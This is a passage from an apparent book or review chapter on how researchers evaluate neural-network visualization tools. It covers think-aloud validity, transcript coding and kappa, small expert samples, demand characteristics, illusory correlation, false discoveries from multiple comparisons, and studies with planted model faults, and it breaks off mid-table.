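### Valid reports of mistaken thoughts

Ericsson and Simon call a report valid if it matches what the person was thinking, even if the thought was wrong. In one card-sorting experiment they discuss, people had to discover a hidden rule for placing cards in two piles, and they stated the rule they were following as they went. When the experimenters rewarded correct placements, people stated the right rule, or one correlated with it, on only 48.4% of trials. In a later replication, people put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials, whether or not they had found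 the rule. The experimenters knew which stated rules were right because they had chosen the hidden rule themselves.

An engineer who saw four clumps in random numbers said that the network had separate groups for indoor and outdoor dogs. Her remark is strong evidence of what she believed, and together with a recording of the screen it shows which part of the display led her to believe it, but it is not evidence about the network. If eleven more engineers said the same, the designers would have strong evidence that the plot misleads people, but still none that the network separates the dogs.

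Thinking aloud is therefore a good way to find out how people read a display. It can also expose a right answer reached by poor reasoning. *Tell Us What You Really Think* (2023) describes two think-aloud studies in which 201 people answered trick questions. The recordings showed that some people answered correctly without reflecting, although researchers usually take a correct answer as a sign of reflection. Likewise, a transcript can reveal that an engineer misread a plot but happened to say something true about the network. Measuring how often users' insights are true is a separate task that requires known answers.

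### How tool sessions depart from the protocol

Usability testers commonly ask participants about their feelings, opinions and reasons during a task. Hertzum and Holmegaard note that these questions affect behaviour, but that testers tend to think the extra information is worth it. *10 Key Takeaways from the Latest Research on Thinking Aloud*, a summary by the user-research company MeasuringU, reports that participants in 27 recorded sessions talked for only about a third of the time, and that 27% of their remarks explained a decision. Tool sessions can depart from the original think-aloud procedure in several ways, each affecting the data differently.

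A demonstration teaches participants what to see. If the designer shows an engineer that a clump in the plot corresponds to a concept, and she later says the same of another clump, she may be applying the lesson rather than discovering anything. Participants still need to learn how to use a complicated tool, so the remedy is to teach them on a different network, with a different kind of finding, and to publish the script.

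The effect of a prompt depends on its wording. "Keep talking" is harmless enough that the original protocol includes it. Asking "Did you notice the cluster on the left?" directs the participant's attention to the cluster, so a yes is weak evidence that she had already noticed it. Ericsson and Simon give the most weight to a thought that someone volunteers, less to one she names in answer to an open question, and the least to a yes. Asking "Why do you think that?" goes further by making her explain, which tends to improve performance. A researcher who keeps asking for reasons may therefore make the tool look better than it would be for someone working alone.

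Sometimes one of the tool's authors operates it while the expert watches and gives instructions. This produces a fuller transcript, because the expert has to put every move into words. Ericsson and Simon describe puzzle experiments that did the same, and they warn that it significantly changes the task. In some of these experiments, people planned more and tried fewer moves. With a visualization tool, the author also knows which settings work and which views are unhelpful. The expert's insight may still be her own, but the session can't show that she would have reached it if she had operated the tool herself.

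In interviews after the session, people can also forget thoughts they had and report thoughts they didn't have. Russo and colleagues asked students to recall their thoughts immediately after each problem, with only their answer in front of them. These students made 25% fewer statements about the addition problems than those who had talked while working, and 74% fewer about the visual puzzles. Showing students the original problem again helped them remember, but Russo and colleagues suspected that it also led them to reconstruct thoughts they had never had. In *Micro-entries*, a paper on how to study people's understanding of interactive data systems, Block and Ragan write that replaying a recording of the session has similar drawbacks, though they consider it useful for clarifying events that the researchers observed.

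Researchers can still ask for explanations. Block and Ragan recommend asking users repeatedly to write down the patterns they have noticed and how they explain them, because this records how their understanding changes and encourages them to think harder. That suits a study of what people come to believe about a system. But the questions then become part of what is being tested, and researchers should report this in the paper. They should also mark which quotes answered a question, and include the question. The pressure to please a researcher who built the tool is also a problem in all these sessions.

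### Coding the transcript

A one-hour session can produce hundreds of remarks, and researchers who pick out the interesting ones from memory will tend to pick those that suit them. To avoid this, they can code the session by transcribing all of it, splitting the transcript into separate remarks, and giving each remark a label from a list with written definitions. They should test the list on a few transcripts, exclude those transcripts from the results, and finalize the list before counting anything.

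Russo and colleagues sorted statements into perceptions, low-level inferences, high-level inferences, strategies and everything else, a scheme that suits visualization tools quite well. "There are four clumps" is a perception, "these are mostly dogs on grass" is a low-level inference, and "the network separates indoor from outdoor dogs" is a high-level one. These categories show how far each remark goes beyond what is on the screen. A tool study also needs a category for opinions of the tool, and a record of whether each remark was prompted, whether the speaker sounded unsure, and whether she later took it back.

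At least two people should code the remarks independently, preferably people who did not build the tool. To report how well they agree, researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of remarks on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as before. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

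Suppose two coders label 100 remarks as "insight" or "other". Each marks 80 as insights, and they agree on 90:

| | Coder B: insight | Coder B: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: insight | 75 | 5 | 80 |
| Coder A: other | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

By chance, both would say "insight" with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and "other" with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so pₑ is 0.68. Then

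κ = (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.22 / 0.32 ≈ 0.69

The 90% agreement overstates the coders' reliability, because two coders who both give most remarks the same label will often agree by chance. If each had marked only 50 remarks as insights and they had still agreed on 90, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.80. Researchers should calculate kappa before the coders discuss their disagreements, since afterwards it would mostly measure how well they had resolved them.

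Kappa measures whether two people apply the labels in the same way, not whether the remarks are true. Both coders would correctly label the engineer's statement about indoor and outdoor dogs as an insight, and they could reach a kappa of 1 on 100 equally mistaken remarks. Asking them to label each remark true or false wouldn't help if they had only the same misleading plot to judge from.

### Choosing what to quote

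Once researchers have coded every remark, they can report how many participants shared the view in each quote. "Six of eight engineers described the clumps as categories in the network, and two questioned this" is more informative than even the most eloquent quote from one of the six. It is better to count people than remarks, because one talkative participant can supply half the transcript. Labelling quotes by participant also lets readers see when all the enthusiasm comes from one person.

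A reasonable rule is to print a typical remark for each finding along with the strongest remark against it. Complaints about visual clutter, like those in the CNNVis paper, are not evidence about whether an insight is true. The relevant remarks are those in which participants doubt what they have seen, contradict one another or change their minds. Cutting a "maybe" from a quote can make a participant's guess look like a finding.

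Suppose the engineer clicks through a second clump ten minutes after her remark about indoor and outdoor dogs. She expects sofas and carpets, but says, "Hm, more grass. Maybe not, then." A paper that quotes only her first remark could misreport what she thought by the end of the session, even if the quote is exact.

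## Who the experts are and how much their approval shows

Many researchers evaluate their visualization tool by inviting a handful of experts, some of whom advised on the tool or helped write the paper. The value of their unanimous approval as evidence depends on how many experts there were, how the researchers found them, and whether the experts had any way of knowing that their judgements were right.

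### What a small sample can show

Suppose that a share p of all the engineers who might use a tool would approve of it. If researchers pick n of these engineers at random and each answers independently, the chance that all n approve is pⁿ. With p = 0.5 and five engineers, it is about 3%, so five approvals out of five would be surprising if only half of all engineers approved. To find the lowest share that is still reasonably compatible with the result, statisticians set the chance at 5% and solve for p:

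pⁿ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/n)

This is the one-sided 95% lower bound.

| Experts, all approving | Lower bound on approval among all engineers |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 6 | 61% |
| 12 | 78% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |

Five approvals out of five are therefore compatible with almost half of all engineers disliking the tool. If one of the five disapproves, the lower bound on the approval rate falls to 34%. A sample of six, the median in the studies that Sperrle and colleagues reviewed, is only slightly more informative than a sample of five. A small sample is more useful for finding faults, because one engineer who misreads a colour scale is enough to show that the scale can be misread.

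Convenience samples don't support even these bounds, because people who like the look of a tool may be more willing to take part. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 engineers would approve of a tool, and that 10% of these approvers accept an invitation but only 2% of the others do. The volunteers are then 30 approvers and 14 others. Five people picked at random from these volunteers will all approve about 15% of the time, and the researchers will then report a lower bound of 55% when the true share is 30%. Five people picked from all 1,000 engineers would all approve about 0.2% of the time. Recruiting more volunteers wouldn't help, because the approval rate would settle at 68%.

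The formula also assumes that the experts form their opinions separately. If five engineers from one laboratory all defer to its director, their approvals count as only one, and the lower bound for one approval out of one is 5%.

### Experts who helped to design the tool or write the paper

Experts who have advised on a tool, as E3 did on CNNVis, have an advantage when they use it and may also want the project to succeed. Subramonyam and Hullman found several papers in which the same experts advised on the design and then evaluated the result, which they compare to overfitting. Researchers should test a tool on experts who did not help design it, just as engineers test a network on new examples.

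Co-authors are a more extreme case, and they served as expert participants in three of the 52 papers that Subramonyam and Hullman read. A co-author's praise for the tool is an author's opinion of their own work, even if it appears in quotation marks with a participant number.

But researchers shouldn't exclude these people altogether. Few outsiders may know the data well enough to use a specialized tool, and some of the evidence doesn't depend on who supplied it. If a co-author repairs a network and its error on new examples falls, the improvement is as real as if a stranger had made the repair, but her statement that she enjoyed using the tool deserves much less weight.

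### Machine-learning experts in place of domain experts

A tool that explains a network for reading chest X-rays might be meant for radiologists, but machine-learning students are easier to recruit. The students can judge whether the network is training properly. They probably can't tell whether a highlighted patch of lung is a sign of pneumonia or a harmless shadow, so their approval of the heatmap mostly reflects its design. A radiologist can tell the difference but may not know that a heatmap can change with the method used to compute it.

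Some tools require one person to have both domain and modeling knowledge. Subramonyam and Hullman describe a paper that imagined a domain expert "not conversant with complex modeling techniques", but its tool required this person to interpret parameter weights and residuals, which are the differences between a model's predictions and the true values. They also found that almost no papers explicitly described the knowledge a user would need. Without that description, readers can't tell whether the experts in a study resemble the tool's intended users.

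### Favouring what the interviewer made

Participants may also approve because they know what the researcher hopes to hear. Psychologists call the cues that reveal a researcher's hopes demand characteristics. Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012), in *"Yours is Better!"*, measured their effect by interviewing 450 men in Bangalore: 250 auto rickshaw drivers and 200 students at an elite scientific institute. An interviewer showed each man a 21-second music video on two identical phones and asked which looked better, or whether they looked the same. In most interviews, she mentioned that one phone used "my new player".

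In the first experiment, 200 of the men compared identical videos on identical players. The interviewer's video was preferred by 103 men and the other by 41, and only 56 said the two looked the same. Nearly three quarters reported a difference that did not exist, and they favoured the interviewer's video by 2.5 to 1. The ratio was highest, at 35 to 7, when a foreign interviewer questioned rickshaw drivers through a translator. Among the students it was 49 to 25.

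In the second experiment, Dell and colleagues made one video visibly worse by cutting its resolution from 640 × 480 pixels to 120 × 90 and halving its frame rate. They asked 100 men to compare the two videos without mentioning a new player. The interviewer told the other 150 that the worse video was playing on her new player.

| Participants (50 in each row) | Whose player showed the worse video | Preferred the worse video | Preferred the better video | Same |
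|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Nobody's | 1 | 47 | 2 |
| Students | Foreign interviewer's | 10 | 38 | 2 |
| Drivers | Nobody's | 4 | 38 | 8 |
| Drivers | Local interviewer's | 18 | 29 | 3 |
| Drivers | Foreign interviewer's, with translator | 27 | 19 | 4 |

The majority of 27 to 19 in the last row could easily be chance, but the change from 4 to 38 could not.

Many of the men gave detailed reasons. One student who had just watched the same video twice praised the interviewer's player for its "better frame rate" and reduced blur. Dell and colleagues take such comments as a sign that people believed what they said, but a polite participant might have invented the same reasons. Either way, the specific technical explanations were not evidence that the videos differed.

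The interviews lasted two or three minutes, all the participants were men, and both interviewers were women. The foreign interviewer always had a translator with the drivers, so her effect on their answers can't be separated from the translator's. Machine-learning experts probably have more in common with the students than with the drivers, and most of the students still chose the better video when the difference was obvious. The students' answers about identical videos are more worrying for tool studies, because an expert usually can't tell from the screen whether an insight is true.

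This kind of bias could also affect comparisons between researchers' own tool and others. The students rated NeuroViz only slightly higher than the other tools, and if they knew which one the researchers had built, that alone might explain the difference. Dell and colleagues advise interviewers to distance themselves from any particular design and to ask for facts rather than opinions.

### Preference and performance

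Sincere approval can also be a poor predictor of how well people work with a system. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports two online experiments in which people looked at 24 photographs of plates of food. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate, and it misjudged a quarter of the plates. The researchers compared two kinds of explanation. One showed four photographs of plates the AI had classed as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognized.

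In the first experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content and an explanation, and predicted the AI's decision. This is a proxy task, because people study the AI's behaviour instead of using its advice. They were right 64% of the time with either kind of explanation, but 62% said they would prefer to work with the AI that showed examples.

In the second experiment, 102 people had to judge the plates themselves. Eighteen had no help, 19 saw only the AI's recommendation, and 65 saw recommendations with each kind of explanation in turn. This time 63% preferred the ingredient lists, and 65% placed more trust in the AI that gave them. When the AI was right, people were about equally accurate with either kind of explanation. When it was wrong, they gave the correct answer 63% of the time with examples but only 48% with the ingredient lists that most of them preferred.

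Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results. Still, the gap between 63% and 48% comes from about three wrong recommendations per person for each kind of explanation, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds. People rated the AI as more helpful when it gave either kind of explanation than when it gave none, and they were also more accurate with explanations (74% against 68%). So preference sometimes matches performance, but researchers have to measure both to know whether it does.

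The difference between the two experiments matters because tool sessions often resemble the proxy task. An engineer who has agreed to evaluate a display will study it closely, but at work she would be trying to fix a model and might only glance at it.

Buçinca and colleagues also had 11 people, mostly graduate students, think aloud while they judged the plates. Eight of the 11 preferred the examples, as people had in the proxy task. The researchers suspect that talking made participants pay more attention to the explanations. That is plausible, and would mean thinking aloud can change which design people prefer even if it has little effect on their accuracy. But the 11 came from local mailing lists and the others from an online marketplace for paid tasks, so the groups may already have differed.

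### When expert intuition deserves trust

None of these participants were experts in what they were judging, so the results might not apply to an engineer with ten years' experience. Some professionals make remarkably good judgements that they can't explain. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) sets out when to trust such judgements. Gary Klein had spent much of his career studying the successes of experts such as fire commanders, while Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his studying errors of intuition. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed.

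They treat skilled intuition as recognition, in which something in the situation brings to mind information the expert has stored in memory. It can be reliable only if the environment is regular, meaning that the cues people can observe have stable relationships to what happens next, and if the expert has had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, and some could recognize a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive. Long-term political forecasting fails the first condition, and highly educated specialists did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers.

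Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them and made his predictions come true.

An expert's confidence is not a good substitute for these conditions. According to Kahneman and Klein, it often depends on how well the evidence fits together rather than on how good it is. Misplaced confidence is a particular risk with tools that show several linked views. If a scatter plot, a heatmap and a list of examples all come from the same activations, they will tend to agree, and the engineer may become more confident without gaining any independent evidence.

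How well a person reading a network meets the conditions depends on the kind of judgement:

| What an engineer says | How she finds out whether she was right |
|---|---|
| "This network is overfitting" | She measures its error on new examples |
| "The training steps are too large" | She makes them smaller and trains again |
| "Turning this feature down will remove the plant words" | She turns it down and reads the output |
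| "This layer separates indoor from outdoor dogs" | Usually she doesn't, unless she designs a test |

A trained network is a regular environment in one sense, since its weights stay fixed while she studies it. But a cue she learned on one network may not mean the same thing on another, especially one with a different design. The fourth statement has a more serious problem, because nothing in her ordinary work would correct it. She could make such statements for years without learning how many were false.

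Some experts do get a great deal of feedback. An engineer who trains networks may diagnose hundreds of failures and learn within hours whether each remedy worked. E3 got this kind of feedback when his stalled network began to train. A researcher whose work is turning features up and down can test dozens of predictions in a morning. People like this plausibly develop real skill, and tool designers should take their hunches seriously.

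But retraining mostly tests the remedy rather than the explanation behind it. E3's remedy, batch normalization, helps with several problems, so his network might have recovered even if his explanation was partly wrong. Similarly, an engineer who collects more photographs whenever she sees a gap in a scatter plot will often get better accuracy whether or not the gap meant anything. She may then trust her reading of scatter plots for the same bad reason that the physician trusted his hunches about typhoid. Interventions give better feedback, provided she predicts a specific change beforehand.

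Kahneman and Klein also note that most professionals are skilled at some parts of their job and not at others, which they call fractionated expertise. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking accounts receivable but much less good at spotting signs of fraud. Similarly, an engineer's record of repairing networks is a much stronger reason to believe her about repairs than about what a layer represents. Tool papers would be more informative if they reported whether each expert had made this kind of judgement before and learned whether it was right, as well as her job title and years of experience.

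### Errors that experts share

Several experts can independently make the same observation and all be wrong. The classic evidence comes from experiments by the psychologists Loren and Jean Chapman, which Watts, Smith and Lilienfeld (2015) describe in *Illusory Correlation*, an encyclopedia entry. In the 1960s many clinical psychologists used the Draw-a-Person test to infer a patient's personality from his drawings of people. The Chapmans asked clinicians which features of a drawing went with which traits. Of those who replied, 91% linked unusual eyes to suspiciousness, and 82% linked a large head to intelligence. Many earlier studies had found no such relationships.

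The Chapmans then showed drawings to students who did not know the test. Each drawing came with statements about the person who had supposedly made it, such as that he was suspicious of other people. The Chapmans had paired the drawings and statements so that no feature of the drawings was correlated with any symptom. The students nevertheless reported the same relationships as the clinicians. Both groups apparently relied on associations most people share, such as the one between eyes and watchfulness, and years of practice had not corrected the clinicians' error.

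Training may even make such errors worse. Watts and colleagues describe a later experiment in which researchers paired the scales of a personality questionnaire with descriptions of behaviour so that the two were unrelated. Undergraduates saw false links for six of the ten descriptions, while graduate students who had taken a course on the questionnaire saw them for nine.

King and Koehler (2000), in *Illusory Correlations in Graphological Inference*, found the same effect with handwriting. People who knew nothing about handwriting analysis looked through 40 samples, each randomly paired with a personality profile, and reported the relationships that professional analysts claim to see. In a second experiment, King and Koehler built in real and nearly perfect correlations, which for some participants ran opposite to the analysts' claims. Participants' judgements still leaned towards those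 claims after King and Koehler allowed for the real correlations. They also cite a review of more than 200 studies that reports agreement separately from accuracy. Analysts' interpretations of the same handwriting correlated with one another at 0.42 on average, and untrained people's at 0.30. Inferences from handwriting correlated with personality at 0.12 at most when all the writers had copied the same text.

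Labelling a neuron is a similar task. Five machine-learning experts might look at the images that activate a neuron most, notice wheels, and all call it a car detector because wheels suggest cars to everyone, even if the neuron responds to dark circles. One way to test what their expertise contributes is to show the same images to people who have never trained a network. If these people give the same label, the experts' agreement probably reflects common associations more than knowledge of networks. The label may still be correct, but it needs evidence other than the experts' agreement.

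Replacing the experts with language models wouldn't remove this problem. DECODE's designers worried that their three models might share a bias, and since language models learn from human writing, they have probably picked up many of the associations that misled the clinicians. Repeated runs of one model also aren't independent participants. If a model approved of a tool in all of 1,000 runs, the formula would give a lower bound of 99.7%, but that figure would describe the model's answers, not engineers' opinions.

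## How often visual insights are true when the answer is known

The Chapmans had paired the drawings with the symptoms themselves, so they could tell that their students were seeing false relationships. Visualization researchers have tested charts the same way. They generate a dataset from a formula, let people explore it, and check each reported insight against the formula. In the best-known of these experiments, more than 60% of the insights were false. Part of the explanation is that the more pictures someone searches through, the more likely they are to find a pattern that arose by chance.

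### Why many looks produce false patterns

Random data often look patterned. Suppose an engineer looks at charts of pure noise, and each has a probability a of showing something she would take for a real pattern. If the charts are independent, the chance that none of k charts fools her is (1 − a)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − a)ᵏ

With a = 0.05, this is 5% for one chart, 40% for ten and 64% for 20. Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem.

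People can make these comparisons without noticing. *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* (Zhao, De Stefani and colleagues, 2016) describes a user who opens a chart of men and women in a census and then selects the people who earn over $50,000. The bars shift towards men, and she concludes that men earn more. She has compared two distributions without running a statistical test. Zhao and colleagues argue that software should treat nearly every filtered chart as a test, unless the user says she is only describing the data.

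The share of reported insights that are false depends partly on the base rate, which is the share of inspected patterns that are real. Suppose an engineer inspects 100 patterns, of which 10 are real. She reports 80% of the real ones and 10% of the others, which makes 8 true insights and 9 false ones. More than half of her insights are false, even though she judged 89 of the 100 patterns correctly. If 50 of the patterns had been real, she would have reported 40 true insights and 5 false ones at the same rates, so only 11% would have been false.

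Zhao and colleagues also work through the same case with a stricter error rate of 5%, the usual standard in statistics, and still get about five false findings out of 13.

### The experiment behind the 60% figure

Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues recruited 28 students at an American research university, 25 of them undergraduates, for *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis* (2018). All had taken at least an introductory statistics course and had some experience with data-analysis software. *To design interfaces for exploratory data analysis, we need theories* (2021) calls them "moderately experienced analysts", which seems to overstate their experience.

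Zgraggen's doctoral thesis, *Towards Accessible Data Analysis* (2018), describes the procedure. Each student explored a different invented table of 300 or 1,000 rows, about either the customers of an online shop or people in a sleep study. The researchers' software had correlated randomly chosen pairs of columns and then drawn the rows at random. For example, age might be correlated with spending but with nothing else. After a 15-minute tutorial, the students had up to 15 minutes to think aloud while they explored the data and wrote down "any reliable observations".

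The experimenter then replayed the recording with each student, including a trace of the student's eye movements, and paused at every interaction to ask what the student had been looking for. This clarified some notes that were ambiguous on their own. For example, one student wrote "Most purchases/month: 30-35 year olds". Her explanation and eye movements showed that she had compared the ages of frequent buyers with those of all customers.

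To make the notes testable, the researchers sorted them into five types: statements about averages, variances, the shapes of distributions, correlations and rankings. They matched each type with the null hypothesis that the pattern doesn't exist. For a note saying that people over 55 sleep less than younger people, the null hypothesis is that both groups sleep equally long on average. When a note was vague, the researchers chose the reading most favourable to the student.

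The researchers could check about 70% of the insights directly against the formula that generated the data. They tested the rest on 100 million rows generated from the same formula. They left out six insights, for instance because a student had misread the display or relied on outside knowledge, so the results mostly measure how often people mistook noise for a pattern.

The remaining 155 insights break down as follows, with the published averages per student converted into totals:

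| What the student reported | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| There is a pattern | 28 | 91 |
| There is no pattern | 35 | 1 |

The "over 60%" false figure comes from the average student being right 37.5% of the time across both rows of the table. When the average student claimed that a pattern existed, 74% of those claims were false. The 74% figure is more relevant to tool papers, because they mostly report discoveries.

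The design made false discoveries likely. A table with 12 columns has 66 pairs, and the researchers had linked only six of them, so the share of real relationships was close to that in the base-rate example. A student who called every pair unrelated would have been right about nine times in ten. Not every insight concerned a pair of columns, but the low base rate helps explain why the students were nearly always right when they reported no pattern and usually wrong when they reported one.

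One false insight can also misdirect the rest of an analysis. A student wrongly concluded that people who fall asleep faster sleep better, then spent the rest of her session looking for things that affect how fast people fall asleep.

### What checking the insights achieved

Zgraggen illustrates the possible checks with random data for an imaginary charity that sends its new donors a gift each year. About half of them usually donate again. An analyst looks through charts covering ten years and notices that many more people donated again in the year when the gift was a USB drive. A standard test on that year's data gives a p-value of 0.028, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise 2.8% of the time if the gift had no effect. This is below the customary limit of 0.05, so the USB drive appears to have increased repeat donations.

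But the analyst tested that year because it stood out. One remedy is to send the USB drive again and test the new data, where the effect disappears. The other is to correct for all the years he looked at. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of all m comparisons from smallest to largest. It compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 2 × 0.05/m, and so on, and accepts every result up to the last one that passes. On average, at most about 5% of the accepted results should then be false. After this correction, the p-value for the USB drive is 0.306, far above 0.05.

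The researchers applied the same checks to the students' insights. When they tested the insights on the data the students had already seen, and corrected only for the insights the students had written down, 11% of the accepted discoveries were false. Testing on a new table generated from the same formula reduced this to about 5%. The original data gave a similar result when the researchers also corrected for comparisons the students had made but not reported. They had to go through the recordings by hand to find these 620 comparisons, about four for each reported insight.

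Most of the false claims failed a test on the same data that had prompted them, so the students had probably treated small differences as meaningful. The drop from 74% to 11% suggests that this was a bigger problem than unreported comparisons, which explain the smaller gap between 11% and 5%.

The statistical tests were sometimes wrong too. One student correctly noticed that slightly more women than men in the sleep data got more sleep, but every test rejected this insight. It was the only one of the 155 insights on which a student did better than all the tests.

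Zgraggen also found no significant relationship between the students' accuracy and their ratings of their own statistical knowledge and experience with charts. This is weak evidence about expertise, since 28 students at one university probably don't differ much. He says the error rate should be treated as anecdotal because it could vary greatly with the users, the tool and the data.

### Incentives and displays of uncertainty

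Sarma, Pu and colleagues (2024), in *Odds and Insights*, argue that whether a 60% error rate is bad depends on the consequences of the mistakes. The students had no stated penalty for a false insight, so they may have tried to find as many patterns as they could. Their charts also did not show uncertainty directly, such as with error bars.

Sarma and colleagues therefore gave 180 online crowdworkers a scored task with a possible bonus for better scores. Each participant saw charts of 12, 16 or 20 sales regions at once and had to decide which regions were profitable on average. The charts were based on the profits of 20 of the 200 stores in each region. About 30% of the regions were profitable. Participants won 50 points for correctly calling a region profitable and lost 150 for doing so wrongly. They won 10 points for correctly calling a region unprofitable and lost 40 for missing a profitable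 one. Under this scoring, it makes sense to call a region profitable only if the chance that it is exceeds 64%.

A third of the participants saw a dot for each store, a third saw the average with a 50% confidence interval, and a third saw a curve showing how plausible different values of the average were. With intervals, 39% of the regions that people called profitable were not, and with curves the figure was 34%. People who saw only dots did worse than a simple statistical rule that judged each chart separately and was wrong about 45% of the time. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure kept the error rate below 20%.

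The displays of uncertainty clearly helped, although people who saw them also missed more of the profitable regions. The effect of the rewards is unknown because all participants had the same ones. Hardly anyone seems to have thought about the number of charts. Only two of the 180 participants described a strategy that planned for it in advance, while many became more cautious after seeing their score fall.

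Showing people more of the raw data doesn't seem to be enough to make their conclusions more accurate. In *Exploring the Effects of Aggregation Choices on Untrained Visualization Users' Generalizations* (2020), Nguyen, Qiao and colleagues generated data with the same method as the shopping data and asked untrained crowdworkers to draw conclusions from it. The charts showed averages, individual data points, or both. The type of chart had no reliable effect on accuracy, whether the sample had 1,000 rows or 50. People who saw only individual points were slightly less confident, which is at least appropriate for noisy data.

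### Stating beliefs before seeing the data

Another possible remedy is to ask people what they expect before they see a chart. *Visual Belief Elicitation Reduces the Incidence of False Discovery* (Koonchanok, Tawde and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 80 crowdworkers and 16 questions, such as how a programmer's income relates to free time. Half the participants first drew the trend line they expected and indicated how uncertain they were. Everyone then saw a scatterplot and described what they thought the true relationship was. Most of the plots had only nine points, and in six of the 16 the researchers chose a sample that misrepresented the true relationship.

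People who stated their beliefs first were right 54% of the time, compared with 44.5% for the others. Of the relationships they reported, 47.2% were false, compared with 53.5% for the others. Stating beliefs first therefore helped, but the error rate remained high. Half of the questions had a real relationship behind them, so someone who reported a relationship every time would have been wrong about half the time. In a second experiment, Koonchanok and colleagues also highlighted the sample's uncertainty and the evidence against people's beliefs, but this did not significantly improve the results further.

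The benefit may depend on people's beliefs being right. Koonchanok and colleagues chose the true relationships to match the average expectations of 40 other crowdworkers, so people who relied more on their expectations would tend to do better. In the Draw-a-Person test, common beliefs were wrong, so asking the clinicians to state them first might have made their judgements worse.

### How far the 60% figure can be generalized

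The experiments differed in how many of the possible patterns were real, which makes their error rates hard to compare:

| Study and condition | Share of patterns that were real | Share of reported patterns that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Zgraggen and colleagues | About 10% of column pairs | 74% |
| Sarma and colleagues, intervals | 30% | 39% |
| Sarma and colleagues, curves | 30% | 34% |
| Koonchanok and colleagues, no prior beliefs stated | 50% | 53.5% |
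| Koonchanok and colleagues, beliefs stated first | 50% | 47.2% |

The engineer in the base-rate example reports 80% of real patterns and 10% of the others, so 53% of the reports would be wrong if 10% of the patterns were real, but only 23% if 30% were real. The gap between the students and Sarma and colleagues' participants could therefore partly reflect the data they were given. Much of the high error rate in the third study probably comes from its tiny, deliberately misleading samples.

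The task also matters. Sarma and colleagues cite a study by Battle and Heer in which people used the commercial tool Tableau to answer specific questions, such as which of four parts of an aircraft seemed to get damaged most. At most 25% of the answers were wrong. Battle and Heer suggest that their participants were better with data and that focused questions made them more careful. Pu and Kay, in *The Garden of Forking Paths in Visualization* (2018), mention another objection, by Hullman and Heer, that people exploring data may be getting to know it rather than testing hypotheses. That fairly describes much exploration, but the students had been told to report reliable observations.

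### What carries over to experts inspecting networks

All these studies used tables of data or simple charts, and their participants were students or crowdworkers. Their percentages can't be applied to machine-learning experts who inspect neural networks, partly because nobody knows what share of the patterns visible in a network are real. Studies of practitioners looking for faults planted in a model are more similar to that work.

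The same arithmetic applies to neural networks. If an engineer's standard for neurons that respond to dogs wrongly accepts 5% of unrelated neurons, she will find about 50 "dog neurons" in a layer of 1,000 that contains none. The problem remains if a tool ranks all 1,000 neurons and shows her only the best match, because the search still covered 1,000. *VizRec* (2018), a paper about software that recommends charts, notes that an unlimited search will eventually find something "interesting" in random data. A correction for this therefore has to cover every chart the software could have recommended.

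Adjusting a display's settings adds to the problem. If an engineer tries several layers and t-SNE settings until clear clumps appear, she has made many comparisons, even if she saves only the last plot. Pu and Kay call this the forking paths problem, a term for any flexibility in an analysis that leads to unreliable conclusions.

How much random sampling can mislead an engineer depends on what she claims. Pu and Kay distinguish retrieving information from a dataset from generalizing beyond it. When E3 used CNNVis and saw that most of the displayed connections in his stalled network were negative, he was describing fixed weights, so random sampling could not have misled him, however many views he had opened. An engineer who says "This neuron responds to dogs" is generalizing from the photographs she has looked at to others. If she says "Networks of this design develop dog neurons", she is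 generalizing to networks that nobody has trained yet, and testing that claim requires training several.

Checking on fresh data should be easier for the engineer than for most analysts, because she can often run thousands of new photographs through a network in minutes. The charity had to wait a year for new donors. If the clumps in her plot came from random numbers, dogs on grass would probably not group together again. But a pattern can recur for a reason she hasn't thought of. A neuron that responds to grass will still look like a dog neuron if most of the dogs in the new photographs are also standing on grass. Some patterns may appear even in a network with random weights.

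Expertise could raise or lower an engineer's error rate. If she knows which patterns are plausible, she may inspect better candidates than a student would, which raises the base rate of true ones. But she may also share her colleagues' mistaken associations, and stating them beforehand would not correct them.

Researchers who record think-aloud sessions could at least count the comparisons participants make, as Zgraggen and colleagues did, and report that number alongside the insights.

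## Whether practitioners find faults planted in a model

The students who explored invented shopping data mistook a lot of noise for patterns. An engineer inspecting a model often has a different job, finding what is wrong with it. To test how well people do this, researchers plant a fault (an error or behaviour added on purpose) in the data or the model and count how many people find it.

### Six problems in an income model

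Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, ran such a test with 11 data scientists at a large technology company. Each received data from the 1994 US census, a model trained to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, a visualization tool and ten questions. Six used a tool for generalized additive models, which predict by adding up a separate curve for each feature, so the tool can plot the curve for age on its own. The other five used SHAP, which divides the credit for each prediction among the features.

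Kaur and colleagues had first asked six other data scientists about problems in their daily work. They built six of these problems into the exercise, with a question about each:

| Problem | How it appeared in the exercise | Noticed by (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated data | A question about whether the 1994 model would work today, after adjusting for inflation | 10 |
| Too few cases to learn from | A request to improve the model using explanations of 20 misclassified people | 8 |
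| Badly filled missing values | Age changed to 38, the average, for 10% of people earning over $50,000 | 4 |
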